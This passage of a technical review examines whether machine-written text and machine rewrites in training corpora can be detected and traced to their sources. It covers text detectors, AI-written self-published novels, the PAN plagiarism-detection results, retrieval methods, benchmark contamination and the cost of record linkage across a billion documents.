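The experiments were tiny. In the first, Myakala and colleagues built 36 corpora of 20 documents each from eight clean sentences and six repetitive templates that stood in for machine text. The combined score ranked the corpora by contamination with a correlation of 0.93, but lexical diversity alone did better, at 0.97. The second experiment used real output from four small language models, and the program had an 82% to 96% chance of scoring a machine document above a human one, though it compared only 12 documents of each kind at a time.

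The threshold was set to give 5% false alarms, and the actual rate was between 4.4% and 6.7% across six kinds of text. A cruder way of setting the threshold gave rates of up to 21%. However, five of the six kinds of text came from templates, not real documents.

Myakala and colleagues also tested whether filtering helps a model learn. They mixed eight invented facts into a corpus that was 70% contaminated and trained a small model on it. The model learned seven or eight of the facts without filtering, so there was no damage to repair. When they removed the highest-scoring 75% of the text, it learned only five or six, because the filter had begun to delete the facts.

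Computing time is another obstacle. Running the three small models on one processor core took between 3,674 and 7,047 hours per billion tokens, and Myakala and colleagues had no graphics processor to test a faster version. They also did not compare SynthSentry with the obvious alternative of averaging an ordinary detector's scores over the batch.

The contamination also included no rewrites of identifiable works. A close paraphrase keeps its source's names and unusual subject matter, so its vocabulary might look more human than the vocabulary of text a machine writes from scratch. SynthSentry is a reasonable design, but there is little evidence yet that it would detect machine rewrites in a real corpus.

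### AI text in self-published novels

Researchers have already used ordinary detectors to measure machine prose in a market where sellers do not admit to it. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, studied 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. After excluding books with almost no sales, they chose titles at random within each genre. They ran the full texts through Pangram 3.3, which labelled every chapter one stretch of text at a time. A book's score was the percentage of stretches not labelled human-written.

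| Share of the book flagged | Share of books | Share of sales | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

None of the 14,419 books included a statement on whether it contained AI text. The 20% figure depends only moderately on the cut-off, since about 25% of the books had more than a tenth of their text flagged and 15% had more than half.

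The middle group is less reliable than the last. Pangram 3.3 has a reported false-alarm rate of 0.04%. If that rate applied to each stretch of text, about 8% of fully human novels with 200 stretches would be falsely flagged at least once. Such scattered errors could not push a book's score past 25%. But the score also counts stretches labelled as AI-assisted, so the last group could include novelists who wrote their own books and had a model polish them.

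The AI-heavy books sold less on average, but their share of sales rose from near zero in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The highest-earning one made $643,000 in a year. Of 385 authors who released more such books after their first, 287 increased their monthly output. The number of released books in the sample grew 38-fold over the period, while quarterly revenue grew ninefold. In seven of eight genres, revenue per book also fell for books with no AI text. Chakrabarty and colleagues think AI books diluted the market, but they describe the link as an association.

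### Rare expressions from existing books

The detector's scores do not show whether any of these novels derives from another book. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for borrowed language with infini-gram, a search engine from the research institute Ai2 that counts how often a phrase occurs in very large text collections. They called an expression of five or more words rare if it appeared in at most five volumes in Google Books and nowhere in a web collection of 4.7 trillion tokens. One example from an AI-heavy book was "The question circled his mind like a vulture". They then calculated the share of each book made up of such expressions, excluding the book itself from the Google Books search.

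Rare expressions covered 41.6% of the text in the 200 top-selling AI-heavy books, 37.2% in the 200 top sellers with no AI text, and 19.1% in 200 novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards.

The 41.6% is not the share of text that a machine copied, since human bestsellers scored nearly as high. The two groups of bestsellers differ by 4.4 points, while human bestsellers and literary novels differ by 18.1. The kind of fiction therefore seems to matter about four times as much as the use of AI, although Ai2's *Tracing distinctive language in AI-written text* (2026) cautions that the literary books are a reference point, not a matched comparison group. Genre novelists describe many of the same situations, so some of their phrases will coincide.

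The gap was wider among the 50 highest earners in each group, at 45.0% against 37.7%. Among AI-heavy bestsellers, coverage also rose with revenue, by 7.6 points for each tenfold increase. Coverage did not clearly rise with revenue among the human ones, but the evidence that the two groups' trends differ is borderline (p = 0.063).

The matching phrases can't be traced to a single source book either. In an 80,000-word novel, 41.6% is about 33,000 words. If the expressions averaged eight words and did not overlap, there would be about 4,000 of them, each found in up to five books. The coverage figure combines matches from all of those books, and Chakrabarty and colleagues say it cannot establish copying from a specific title. Some of the matching books may also be machine-written, since 404 Media found dozens of apparently AI-generated titles in Google Books. Two novels could then share a phrase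 because a language model often produces it.

A more useful test for tracing a rewrite to its source would count the rare expressions a novel shares with each individual book. A rewrite that kept some of its source's wording might share hundreds with that one book, while matches that come from genre habits would be spread thinly across many books.

Single matches are weak evidence. A student of Chakrabarty's found the phrase "sour tang of fermenting" in a prize-winning short story that readers had accused of being machine-written. The phrase echoes a line on a fan-fiction site. Chakrabarty told Ai2 that such finds are "circumstantial evidence" supporting a detector's score. Desai and colleagues report that the story's author was cleared of misconduct.

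### Polished originals and human plagiarism

Even a perfect detector would sort texts by the wrong property for tracing.

| Text | Derives from another author's work | Machine prose |
|---|---|---|
| An author's own draft, polished by AI | No | Yes |
| A novel that AI wrote from a one-line idea | No | Yes |
| An AI summary of someone else's book | Yes | Yes |
| A copy that a person made by hand | Yes | No |

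The case in the first row is probably very common. Thai and colleagues cite an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests asked it to modify text the user had supplied. Some users will have pasted in someone else's article, but many will have used their own drafts. The source of a polished draft is a file on the author's computer, so a search of published text could not find it.

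*IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Pangram 4 flags human writing that a model has reworked. Pangram 4 flagged 55% of student essays after minor corrections and 94% after a rewrite that kept the content. In another collection, it flagged only 43% of machine paraphrases of human documents. A filter based on Pangram 4 could therefore delete a student's corrected essay and keep a machine paraphrase of someone else's document.

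Supporters of filtering can reply that deleting a page is not an accusation of plagiarism. A developer with billions of pages can do without some originals polished with AI, and near-duplicate matching already removes many of the copies people make by hand. This reply is fair if the only aim is to avoid machine prose, but it is weaker if authors in some fields or countries use AI for corrections much more than others do, because the filter would then remove more of their work.

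IdeaLens, a detector built by Rajendhran and colleagues, tries to identify whether a document's ideas came from a human or a machine, regardless of which one wrote the words. It reduces the document to an outline of its claims, events and organisation, then classifies the outline. Across ten collections of human text that AI had edited or reworded, IdeaLens flagged 5.6% of documents on average, while Pangram 4 flagged 52%. If Pangram flags a text and IdeaLens does not, the text is more likely to be human content in machine prose, as most rewrites are. Using both detectors would help exclude novels that a model invented, but would not distinguish a rewrite of someone else's book from a human original that AI had polished.

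Some models can name a human author without a list of candidates. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, from a 2020 conference, and it named the right reviewer for 55% of them. Rewriting a text with AI only partly hid its author. But the method depends on how much of the author's writing the model has learned from. Another Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, could not name the author of any of 91 stories by writers unknown to it. A name would also give a linkage program only a short list of works, which it would still have to compare with the text to find the source.

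### Fewer pairs to compare

A detector can also reduce the computation needed for linkage by limiting the search to pairs in which one text is machine prose and the other is not. If a share q of the corpus is machine prose, about 2q(1 − q) of pairs remain. That is 36% of pairs when q is 24%, the estimate for the web in August 2026, and 11% when q is 6%, as on .edu and .gov sites. Blocking on a rare name removes far more pairs, but the two methods can work together. The detector's result is also some evidence of which text came first, which is useful when neither page has a date.

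The restriction loses every rewrite that the detector misses. If the detector flagged only 43% of paraphrases, as Pangram 4 did in one collection, the other 57% would never reach the linkage step. The restriction would also lose rewrites of books that their authors had polished with AI, because both the book and the rewrite would count as machine prose.

Treating the flag as one more clue would be safer. If a detector flags 94% of true rewrites and 24% of all pages, a flag adds log2(0.94/0.24), or about 2 bits, to the evidence that a text is a rewrite. If it flags only 43% of rewrites, a flag adds 0.8 bits. Both are small compared with the 9.8 bits for shared names in the earlier example, and the flag does not help distinguish one possible source from another.

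## Whether a rewrite keeps enough of its source to be traced

A rewrite can be traced to its source only if something of the source survives. Most measurements of how much survives come from research on plagiarism detection, where researchers make the rewrites themselves and so know which source each one came from. They work mainly with scientific papers, which use more specialised vocabulary than most web pages or knockoff books, so their results are probably better than a developer could expect from an ordinary corpus.

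### Paraphrased paragraphs

PAN, a series of competitions in text forensics, had a plagiarism task until 2015, and its organisers revived it in 2025 using plagiarism generated by language models. *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025* (Greiner-Petter, Fröbe et al., 2025) describes how they paired papers on similar subjects from arXiv, an archive of scientific preprints, and replaced some paragraphs of one paper with machine paraphrases of paragraphs from the other. In most prompts they requested a paraphrase for a professional audience, but in some they told the model to reuse as few words as possible. Entrants had to find the replaced paragraphs and match each one to its source.

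| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Runs of shared words (a method from 2012) | 0.05–0.08 | 0.54–0.59 |
| Best competition entry | 0.46–0.50 | 0.45–0.48 |
| Linq, an embedding model | 0.82–0.83 | 0.45–0.58 |

Each range covers two ways of averaging, one of which gives long passages more weight. The organisers tested Linq themselves after the competition. It found about four-fifths of the paraphrased text, but around half of its flags were wrong.

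The similar subjects help explain the false matches, since almost any paragraph would have had a fairly similar one in the other paper. To test for false matches, the organisers also had models reword some paragraphs without using the other paper. Two other embedding models, based on Qwen2 and Llama 3.3, matched these unrelated rewordings to the other paper more often than they matched the real paraphrases, about twice as often with Llama 3.3. The competitors' programs flagged the unrelated rewordings less often than the real paraphrases.

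The ranking of methods changed when the organisers ran them on the competition's data from 2012. Linq's recall fell to between 0.42 and 0.45, while the word-run method's rose to between 0.24 and 0.35, and at least 93% of what the word-run method flagged was correct. The comparison is a little unfair to Linq, because it compared whole paragraphs and the copied passages in the older competitions could be as short as part of a sentence. But a pretraining corpus contains both kinds of copying, so a developer would probably need both kinds of method.

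*Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) calls the 2025 test scenario unrealistic because it inserted plagiarised paragraphs into an otherwise genuine paper. It also says that simple embedding comparisons made the replaced paragraphs relatively easy to find. For 2026, the organisers planned texts that a model would write from scratch, using one or more sources.

### Several sources merged into one paper

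Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026*, describe how a language model wrote each new paper:

1. It merged the abstracts of two related papers.
2. It cut the merged abstract to about a third of its length and removed signs that it combined several works.
3. It wrote a full paper from this abstract and the text of both sources, with instructions to paraphrase and not to copy large chunks.
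4. If there was a third or fourth source, it repeated the process, merging that source with the paper it had just written.

The organisers used four models and chose 200 of the resulting papers, which drew on 614 sources in total. Entrants had to rank a pool of 100,000 papers, placing the true sources as near the top as possible.

| Method | Sources in the top 10 | Sources in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
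| Winning entry (BM25 and embeddings) | 85% | 96% |
| BM25 alone | 58% | 78% |
| Linq embeddings alone | 45% | 73% |
| Matching numbers alone | 17% | 22% |

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks documents by the rare words they share with a query. The winning team, JLP, searched for each sentence of the suspicious paper separately with both BM25 and embeddings, then combined the rankings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, which makes sense for a merged text because one sentence is less likely than a whole page to mix material from several sources.

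Finding a source in the top 100 is useful, but another method must still decide which candidates are sources. Cutting 100,000 candidates to 100 multiplies each remaining candidate's odds of being a source by about 1,000, or ten bits. The papers had about three sources each, so at least 96 of the 100 candidates were always wrong. Every paper also had its sources in the pool, so no entrant had to recognise when a paper had no source there.

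### Why rare words last longer than runs of words

BM25 adds up a score for every word that the query and a candidate share. Leaving out adjustments for document length and repeated words, the score for a rare word is approximately:

weight of a shared word = log2(N/n)

Here N is the number of documents in the pool and n is the number that contain the word. In a pool of 100,000 papers, a technical term that occurs in 100 of them has a weight of about ten bits, while a word that occurs in nearly all of them has a weight close to zero. Newcombe and colleagues weighted a shared birthplace in the same way.

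Runs of words are much less likely to survive a paraphrase than single words. If a paraphrase keeps 60% of the words, and each word survives independently of the others, a run of five words has an 8% chance of surviving and a run of eight has less than 2%. Technical terms are often more likely to survive than other words because they have no good synonyms. Greiner-Petter and colleagues think this is why BM25 did so well. Physics accounted for about two-thirds of the test papers' sources, and its terminology often survives heavy paraphrasing. The generated papers were also long enough to contain many such terms.

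However, the 2025 competition required programs to locate the copied passages, while the 2026 competition only required them to rank whole documents. In *Beyond Representational Similarity*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) used the 2025 data for a simpler task, deciding whether one paper reuses anything from another. They tested 6,791 pairs of papers, 70% of which involved reuse.

| Method | Pairs with reuse that it flagged | Pairs without reuse that it flagged |
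|---|---|---|
| Shared runs of characters | 96% | 39% |
| BM25 | 95% | 76% |
| Linq embeddings | 95% | 66% |

Traces of the wording survive across a whole paper, even when they are too scattered to match individual paragraphs to their sources. But BM25, which had ranked sources well, was poor at deciding whether there was any reuse, because two papers on the same narrow subject share rare words whether or not one derives from the other. The mix of pairs also favored lenient thresholds, since flagging every pair would have been right 70% of the time.

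Matching numbers was the weakest of the organisers' three simple baselines in 2026, although they had expected it to work because language models tend to preserve hard facts such as numbers. A model that merges several papers probably drops many of their numbers instead of changing them. That would affect the earlier record-linkage example, which assumed that uncommon figures would agree in 60% of true matches. If the rate were 20%, agreement would add 8.6 bits of evidence for a match instead of 10.2, and disagreement would subtract only 0.3 bits instead of 1.3. A matching uncommon figure would still be strong evidence, but matches would be much less frequent. The competition did not measure this rate directly, because its number-matching baseline did not separate uncommon figures from common ones.

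### Papers chosen for their traces

The 96% figure applies to papers that the organisers selected partly because their sources looked recoverable. The models produced 898 usable papers. After a length filter removed about 30%, two other language models scored the rest for clues that would help someone find the sources, and a third used the scores to choose 50 papers from each generator. The scoring models were told that a good paper "should preserve meaningful retrieval signals". They were also told to penalise papers that were too easy, so the selection did not simply favour the most obvious cases.

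Even so, every method failed on the same paper out of the 200. It was about digital health tools and mental well-being, but its sources were about turning stories into video and about image recognition. The organisers concluded that the model had apparently made up the whole paper. Calling it a rewrite of those sources would accurately record what went into the prompt, but nothing in the text supports the link.

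For a less controlled test, the organisers gave one model, GPT-OSS 120B, three complete papers in a single prompt and asked for a new one. They gave guidance on length but did not select the results for traces of the sources. The table compares the 543 papers in this "one-shot" set with the main set. The last two columns give the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of a score given to each paper: 1 if its highest-ranked true source is first on the list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on.

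| Method | Top 100, main set | Top 100, one-shot set | Mean reciprocal rank, main set | Mean reciprocal rank, one-shot set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 and E5 embeddings | 82% | 93% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| BM25 alone | 78% | 73% | 0.83 | 0.57 |
| Linq embeddings alone | 73% | 79% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Matching numbers alone | 22% | 16% | 0.32 | 0.09 |

The winning team had not supplied code, so its entry has no one-shot result. The combination of BM25 and embeddings found more of the sources in the less filtered set, but every method in the table became worse at ranking a true source first. BM25 ranked one first for at most 57% of the papers. The organisers found a wider spread between easy and difficult papers, and more papers on which nearly every program failed. They suspect the model sometimes ignored a source or invented material.

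Recall may be better on the one-shot set because all three sources of each paper went through only one round of rewriting. In the main set, the first two sources of a four-source paper went through three rounds, and the last went through one. Many programs found the last source of a three-source paper but missed the other two. GPT-OSS was also one of the two models whose papers were easier to trace in the main set, so the choice of model may account for some of the difference.

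### Ordinary rewriting and rare phrases

Privacy researchers have studied the same problem with the aim of preventing documents from being traced. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, took 252 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and 250 Wikipedia biographies, and used a program to hide names and other identifying details. They then looked for runs of one to eight words that occurred in only one document of the full collection of 13,759 judgments or 100,000 biographies. Anyone who searched the collection for such a run would find the original.

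Qwen3-4B, a small language model, rewrote the documents with instructions to preserve their meaning. The rewrites kept 60% of the identifying runs in the judgments and 49% of those in the biographies. Removing the other 40% to 51% gives a document little protection, because one surviving run is enough to trace it to its source. If a document has 20 such runs and each independently has an even chance of surviving, the chance that all of them disappear is about one in a million.

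The news study by Metales and colleagues seems to contradict this, because its program failed to link any of 200 machine-reworded articles to their originals. That program needed many shared runs of five words to make a link, while Lison and Anderson counted any run that was unique in the collection, including single words. The studies also used different models, and phi4 may have changed the wording more than Qwen3-4B did. Together they suggest that a rewrite can still contain distinctive words from its source when it no longer shares enough longer runs to be matched to it.

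A rewriter can deliberately remove those words. When Lison and Anderson gave the model a list of the identifying runs to change, no more than 1% survived. Embedding searches still ranked the original first in the vast majority of cases, even after many rounds of rewriting. In a separate test on the judgments, they blanked out more and more words, and the original stayed very close to the altered text until about half the words were gone. Repeated rewriting therefore seems to have little effect on embedding searches as long as each round preserves the meaning. The early sources in the PAN chains were harder to find because each round also mixed in another paper.

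*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a method between exact runs and embeddings. It searches for runs of words in order but lets each word match a similar one, so "olympics gold medalist" also finds "olympics silver medalist". In a test on machine paraphrases of sentences from educational web pages, with 10,000 documents as possible sources, it ranked the right source first 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.8% for BM25 and 65.5% for exact runs. The advantage over BM25 is small, and the method cannot match a word to a phrase, such as "U.S." to "United States". The test still shows that matching rare words can also work outside scientific papers and on single sentences, although 10,000 documents is a very small pool.

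### A shared source or a shared subject

Guo and colleagues propose a score that comes closer to a match weight. They have a language model calculate how likely the suspicious text is, word by word, first on its own and then with a possible source in the prompt. If P is the suspicious text and S the source, the score is:

gain = log [probability of P given S ÷ probability of P]

Suppose the model gives "forty" a 1 in 500 chance of being the next word after "The fire left". With the original report of the Arden fire in its prompt, it might give "forty" a 1 in 4 chance. That one word adds log2(125), or about seven bits, to the evidence that the text draws on the report. The score can detect a reused argument as well as a reused number, even when the two texts share no wording.

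On the 6,791 pairs from 2025, the average gain per word flagged 97% of the pairs with reuse and 20% of those without, far fewer false alarms than BM25. To check that the score depends on the source's content, Guo and colleagues replaced parts of the source with unrelated news. The gain for the copied passages fell steadily, while the gain for newly written passages stayed near zero.

They then used the score to reorder 1,000 candidates for each PAN 2026 paper. This raised the share of sources in the top ten from 86% to 90%, compared with 85% for the winning team. However, the researchers had also used 160 of the 200 papers to choose their settings. Scoring each candidate requires a separate run of a model with eight billion parameters, so the method only suits a shortlist.

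News about the same event was a harder test. Guo and colleagues took pairs of articles from Multi-News, a dataset that groups reports by event, and treated every pair as independent. BM25 flagged 71% of them. The average gain flagged 63%, which is unsurprising because any report of the Arden fire would make "forty weavers" easier to predict. The calculation compares how predictable a text is with the source and with no other text, but the fair baseline would be another report of the same fire.

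A calibrated version, which uses the distribution of the gains over the words and not only their average, flagged 0.125% of the pairs, or two out of 1,600. A program that never flagged anything would get a perfect score on this test, so the result is excellent only if the version also catches most real rewrites. The 97% recall is for the plain average, however, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between catching rewrites and avoiding false flags. Some of the news pairs may also be real copies, since outlets often run the same agency story, so a rate close to zero could mean that the calibrated version misses reuse.

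### Semantic duplicates of test problems

All of these experiments used rewrites that researchers had made on purpose. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead looked in real training data for the problems that developers use to test language models, in forms that the usual filters miss. They computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data of Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training text, and for all the data used to refine the model afterwards.

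Gemini 3 Flash, a language model, judged whether training texts were semantic duplicates of programming problems from two sets, MBPP and CodeForces. It was given the texts whose embeddings were most similar to each problem's, and a stronger model checked the pairs it accepted. The search found at least one duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of CodeForces problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand to measure the judge's errors. The judge recognised at least 96% of the pairs that stated the same problem. It did worse when the test problem was only a special case of the training text, missing 30.4% of such pairs for CodeForces and 16.5% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their totals are lower bounds, which seems right for MBPP, where about 40% of the most similar texts were duplicates. The CodeForces total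 is less certain because, with 100 candidates per problem, a false-acceptance rate of even 1% would give 63% of problems at least one false duplicate, though the second check should have removed many of these.

The usual filters caught very little:

| Filter | CodeForces duplicates caught | MBPP duplicates caught |
|---|---|---|
| MinHash with 13-word matching | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Shared runs of 13 words (GPT-3's filter) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
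| Shared run of 50 characters (GPT-4's filter) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| All the tested filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

MinHash, which looks for texts that share most of their wording, caught about one of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs. Matching 13 words on its own did much better, so the added requirement of high overall similarity probably excluded most of the pairs. SoftMatcha 2, which also matches similar words, found few additional test problems. Yoneda and colleagues searched a large web corpus for 2,564 test problems. Exact matching flagged 338, and SoftMatcha 2 flagged 36 more, of which 29 were real matches.

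These numbers offer little evidence about how often filters miss machine rewrites. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem, even when nobody derived one from the other. For example, thousands of programmers must have independently written a function for the volume of a sphere. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the problem statements were different and only the algorithm was the same. Paraphrases in the same language and near-verbatim restatements together made up 25% of the CodeForces pairs and 22% of the MBPP pairs. Deliberate rephrasings were also relatively rare in Olmo 3's data.

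### Training on duplicates that filters miss

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested whether the duplicates affect a model. They fine-tuned Olmo 3, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. These examples were duplicates of half the problems in each of three tests. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first on the problems whose duplicates the model had seen and then on the other half.

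| Extra training | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact duplicates | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5 / 86.0–87.9 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 28.0–39.2 / 28.4–36.8 |
| Similar embeddings but not duplicates | 65.3–68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

For the murder mysteries, new stories with the same logic helped the model as much as the originals, and they also improved its results on mysteries it had not seen. For MBPP, semantic duplicates helped less than exact ones on the seen problems but more on the unseen ones. Semantic duplicates of the ZebraLogic logic puzzles barely helped, and one heavily altered set made the model worse. The ZebraLogic results are hard to interpret because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half the puzzles.

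A higher test score does not necessarily mean that a model reasons better. Scores on a second set of detective puzzles stayed flat after the MuSR training, but this was a weak check because Olmo 3 was already close to guessing on them. Training on the MBPP duplicates did raise accuracy on another programming test, HumanEval, from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

In a more realistic experiment, the researchers mixed 500 semantic duplicates of MuSR problems into a training set of 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on unseen mysteries was higher than with clean data in all three models they tried:

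| Model | Clean data | With semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.0% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 63.3% | 74.7% |

Each of the 125 seen mysteries had four duplicates, a rate the researchers had estimated from MBPP. They had found no natural duplicates of MuSR, the test they used, so the rate was realistic only for MBPP. Olmo 3 showed no benefit after five passes, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

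Texts that a wording filter would miss can therefore change a model's abilities. Training on texts that were only close in embedding space had little effect on MuSR and MBPP, so a developer who deleted everything above a similarity threshold would also remove much material unrelated to the gains.

### Which rewrites stay traceable

A paraphrase of a long, specialised document is the easiest rewrite to trace. It usually keeps enough rare words for BM25 to find the source and enough of the meaning for embeddings to find it. The court judgments remained traceable even without names. A merger is also traceable to most of its sources if the model worked directly from each of them. A source is harder to trace if it has gone through several rounds of merging or if the model largely ignored it.

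Short summaries are probably harder to trace because they have room for only a few distinctive details. None of these experiments tested a book summary like the one of Stern's book. The closest evidence is Dasanaike's matching of bill summaries to bills, which was more successful. Translations share almost no words with their sources except names and numbers, so tracing them would depend heavily on embeddings that work across languages. An expansion should keep its source's rare words, but the added material dilutes the evidence, so searching sentence by sentence would probably work better than comparing whole texts. Sources written in ordinary vocabulary, such as general advice, may leave few traces in any kind of rewrite.

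None of these studies tests a full record-linkage model. BM25 adds up weights for rare words, but it ignores disagreements and does not estimate how often each clue survives rewriting. Guo and colleagues compute a likelihood ratio, but they use a language model's predictions instead of measured rates of agreement. Lison and Anderson consider the Fellegi–Sunter model poorly suited to free text because it assumes a table with few fields, though they accept its central idea that several weak clues can identify a document as surely as one strong one.

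Extracting the fields proposed in the record linkage section would create such a table. A fair test would use rewrites that weren't selected for the traces they keep of their sources, include some texts with no source in the pool, and add independent texts on the same subjects to measure false links.

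## Whether linkage can work on a whole corpus, and what to do with a match

Most of the experiments that traced rewrites to their sources searched no more than 100,000 documents, but a pretraining corpus can contain billions. Searching that many takes far more computation, and even a very low error rate produces many false matches.

### How false matches add up

Suppose a developer searches a corpus of a billion documents for machine rewrites. Blocking leaves ten candidates for each document, so the program must compare ten billion pairs. Suppose also that ten million of these pairs consist of a rewrite and its source, and that the program correctly links 80% of them, or eight million. Its precision then depends on the false-match rate, which is the share of the non-matching pairs that it wrongly links.

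| False-match rate | True matches | False matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 million | 100 million | 7% |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 10 million | 44% |
| 0.01% | 8 million | 1 million | 89% |

A false-match rate of 1% is too high when there are about 1,000 wrong pairs for every right one. As a match weight, the prior odds are about −10 bits. A link from a program with a 1% rate adds log2(0.8/0.01), or 6.3 bits, which is too little to overcome them. At 0.01%, a link adds 13 bits, which is enough.

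No experiment in the previous section demonstrated a false-match rate of 0.01% together with a recall of 80%. The calibrated score from Guo and colleagues came closest, with a false-match rate of 0.125%. At that rate, precision in the example would be 39% if the score still found 80% of the rewrites, which is unknown. To be 95% confident that a program's false-match rate is below 0.01%, a developer would need to test about 30,000 unrelated pairs without an error. Those pairs would also need to have passed blocking, because random pairs from a corpus are much easier to tell apart.

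Embedding similarity alone does not reliably identify duplicates. When Li and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o judge pairs of web documents, it classified 85% of those with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.92 as non-duplicates. Their points system lowered the error rate to between 22% and 44%, depending on the similarity. This step deleted about 1.5 billion of 8 billion documents, so if those rates apply to the deletions, at least 300 million were mistakes.

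Models still did better with this deduplication step than without it, so a developer who only wants a better model may be able to tolerate such errors. Recording that one author's book derives from another's requires much higher precision.

### A staged search

To limit the cost, a developer could reserve the more expensive methods for pairs that cheaper ones have selected:

1. The program blocks on rare names, uncommon figures and distinctive phrases, many of which survive ordinary rewriting, as Lison and Anderson found.
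2. An embedding search adds each document's nearest neighbours, which may share none of those features.
3. The program compares the fields of each pair, such as names and order of topics, and adds up the match weights.
4. A language model reads the doubtful pairs, and people check a sample of its decisions.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a similar sequence for near-duplicates in pretraining text. The pipeline hashes whole documents, uses MinHash to find candidates, and then usually checks them by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. This check would reject most paraphrases, so a search for rewrites has to compare fields instead.

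The embedding search can also stop early for documents that have no close match. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SieveIVF*, sorted embeddings into partitions and searched the nearest partitions first. Their program ended a search after eight partitions in a row yielded nothing above the similarity threshold. On four collections of ten million image embeddings from Tencent, this made the search four to eight times as fast and lost at most 1.13 percentage points of recall. In the collection of web page images, 75% had no match above the threshold. The share would probably be higher in a search for rewrites.

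### What the search would cost

The table applies published speeds and prices to the billion documents in the example. The assumptions are that documents average 1,300 tokens and that 1% of the ten billion pairs are doubtful.

| Stage | Amount of work | Published speed or price | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing embeddings | 1 billion documents | 2 million documents in 21 GPU-hours | 10,500 GPU-hours |
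| Extracting fields | 1.3 trillion tokens | 10,000 tokens per second | 36,000 GPU-hours |
| Comparing fields | 10 billion pairs | 222,000 pairs per second | 12.5 hours |
| Judging doubtful pairs | 100 million pairs | $450 per million pairs | $45,000 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work on one graphics processor. The embedding speed comes from a run over French web pages described in *DS@GT at LongEval* (2025). That run used the V100, an old processor, so current hardware should be faster. The extraction speed is the one Alrashed and Orabona assumed for scoring text with an efficient model. Pavani, Aluri and colleagues measured the speed and price of comparing pairs in a record-linkage system at Walmart in *Entity Resolution in Practice* (2026).

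At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, the total is about $140,000. A corpus of 30 billion documents would cost around $4 million if ten candidates per document were still enough. A large AI company could afford either amount, and developers have already done similar work. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) describes using a 500-million-parameter model to classify 23.6 billion documents.

The estimate leaves out blocking, searching the embeddings, and engineering time. It could also be too low because a model judging a doubtful pair might have to read two long documents, whereas the records that Pavani and colleagues compared had between 3 and 17 short fields. Mergers could add to the total too, since they are easier to trace sentence by sentence, which would require many more embeddings. At the size that Hu and colleagues used, one embedding for each of a billion documents would take up about 3 terabytes,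 and 40 for each would take up more than 100 terabytes.

A developer could save computation by embedding only the start of each document. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) reports that its developers embedded the first 512 tokens once and reused those embeddings to classify tens of billions of documents. The embeddings worked well for properties that are apparent from the opening paragraphs, but less well for document type, which depends more on the whole text. If used for tracing, they would miss a source that a rewrite used only in its later sections.

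Splitting the corpus would be a worse way to save resources. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) divided Common Crawl into 100 parts and searched each for near-duplicates separately. This works for spam and software licences, which have copies in every part, but a rewrite with only one source has about a 1% chance of being in the same part as that source. Memory limits make some splitting hard to avoid. The filter in *FLUX* (2026), which records the runs of words that have already appeared, could handle two crawls at once, but a single filter for all 116 crawls would not have fitted in memory.

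People can judge very few of the pairs. *TROVE* (2025) reports that eight graduate students, with suggestions from GPT-4o, spent about 510 hours identifying the sources of 5,199 sentences, or about six minutes per sentence. At that speed, checking just 1% of the 100 million doubtful pairs would take 100,000 hours. Checking the 30,000 test pairs would take 3,000 hours, which is more realistic.

No one appears to have published a record-linkage run over a pretraining corpus to find machine rewrites. The closest work is Spiesberger and colleagues' search for semantic duplicates of test problems, and embedding-based deduplication like that of Li and colleagues. Neither tried to identify which document was the source of another. The cost estimate is therefore only a calculation, and the precision of a real run is unknown.

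### Chained matches

False matches do more damage when a program groups matched texts together. Pavani and colleagues give an example with three restaurant records: one for Sakura Sushi in Portland, one for Sakura Sushi in Seattle, and one with only the name. The incomplete record matches both others because nothing in it conflicts with them. A program that groups all linked records then treats the two restaurants as one, without comparing them directly.

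A short summary could have the same effect. "The mill burned in 1911" fits the history of any town whose mill burned that year, so it could cause several unrelated histories to be wrongly grouped as one work.

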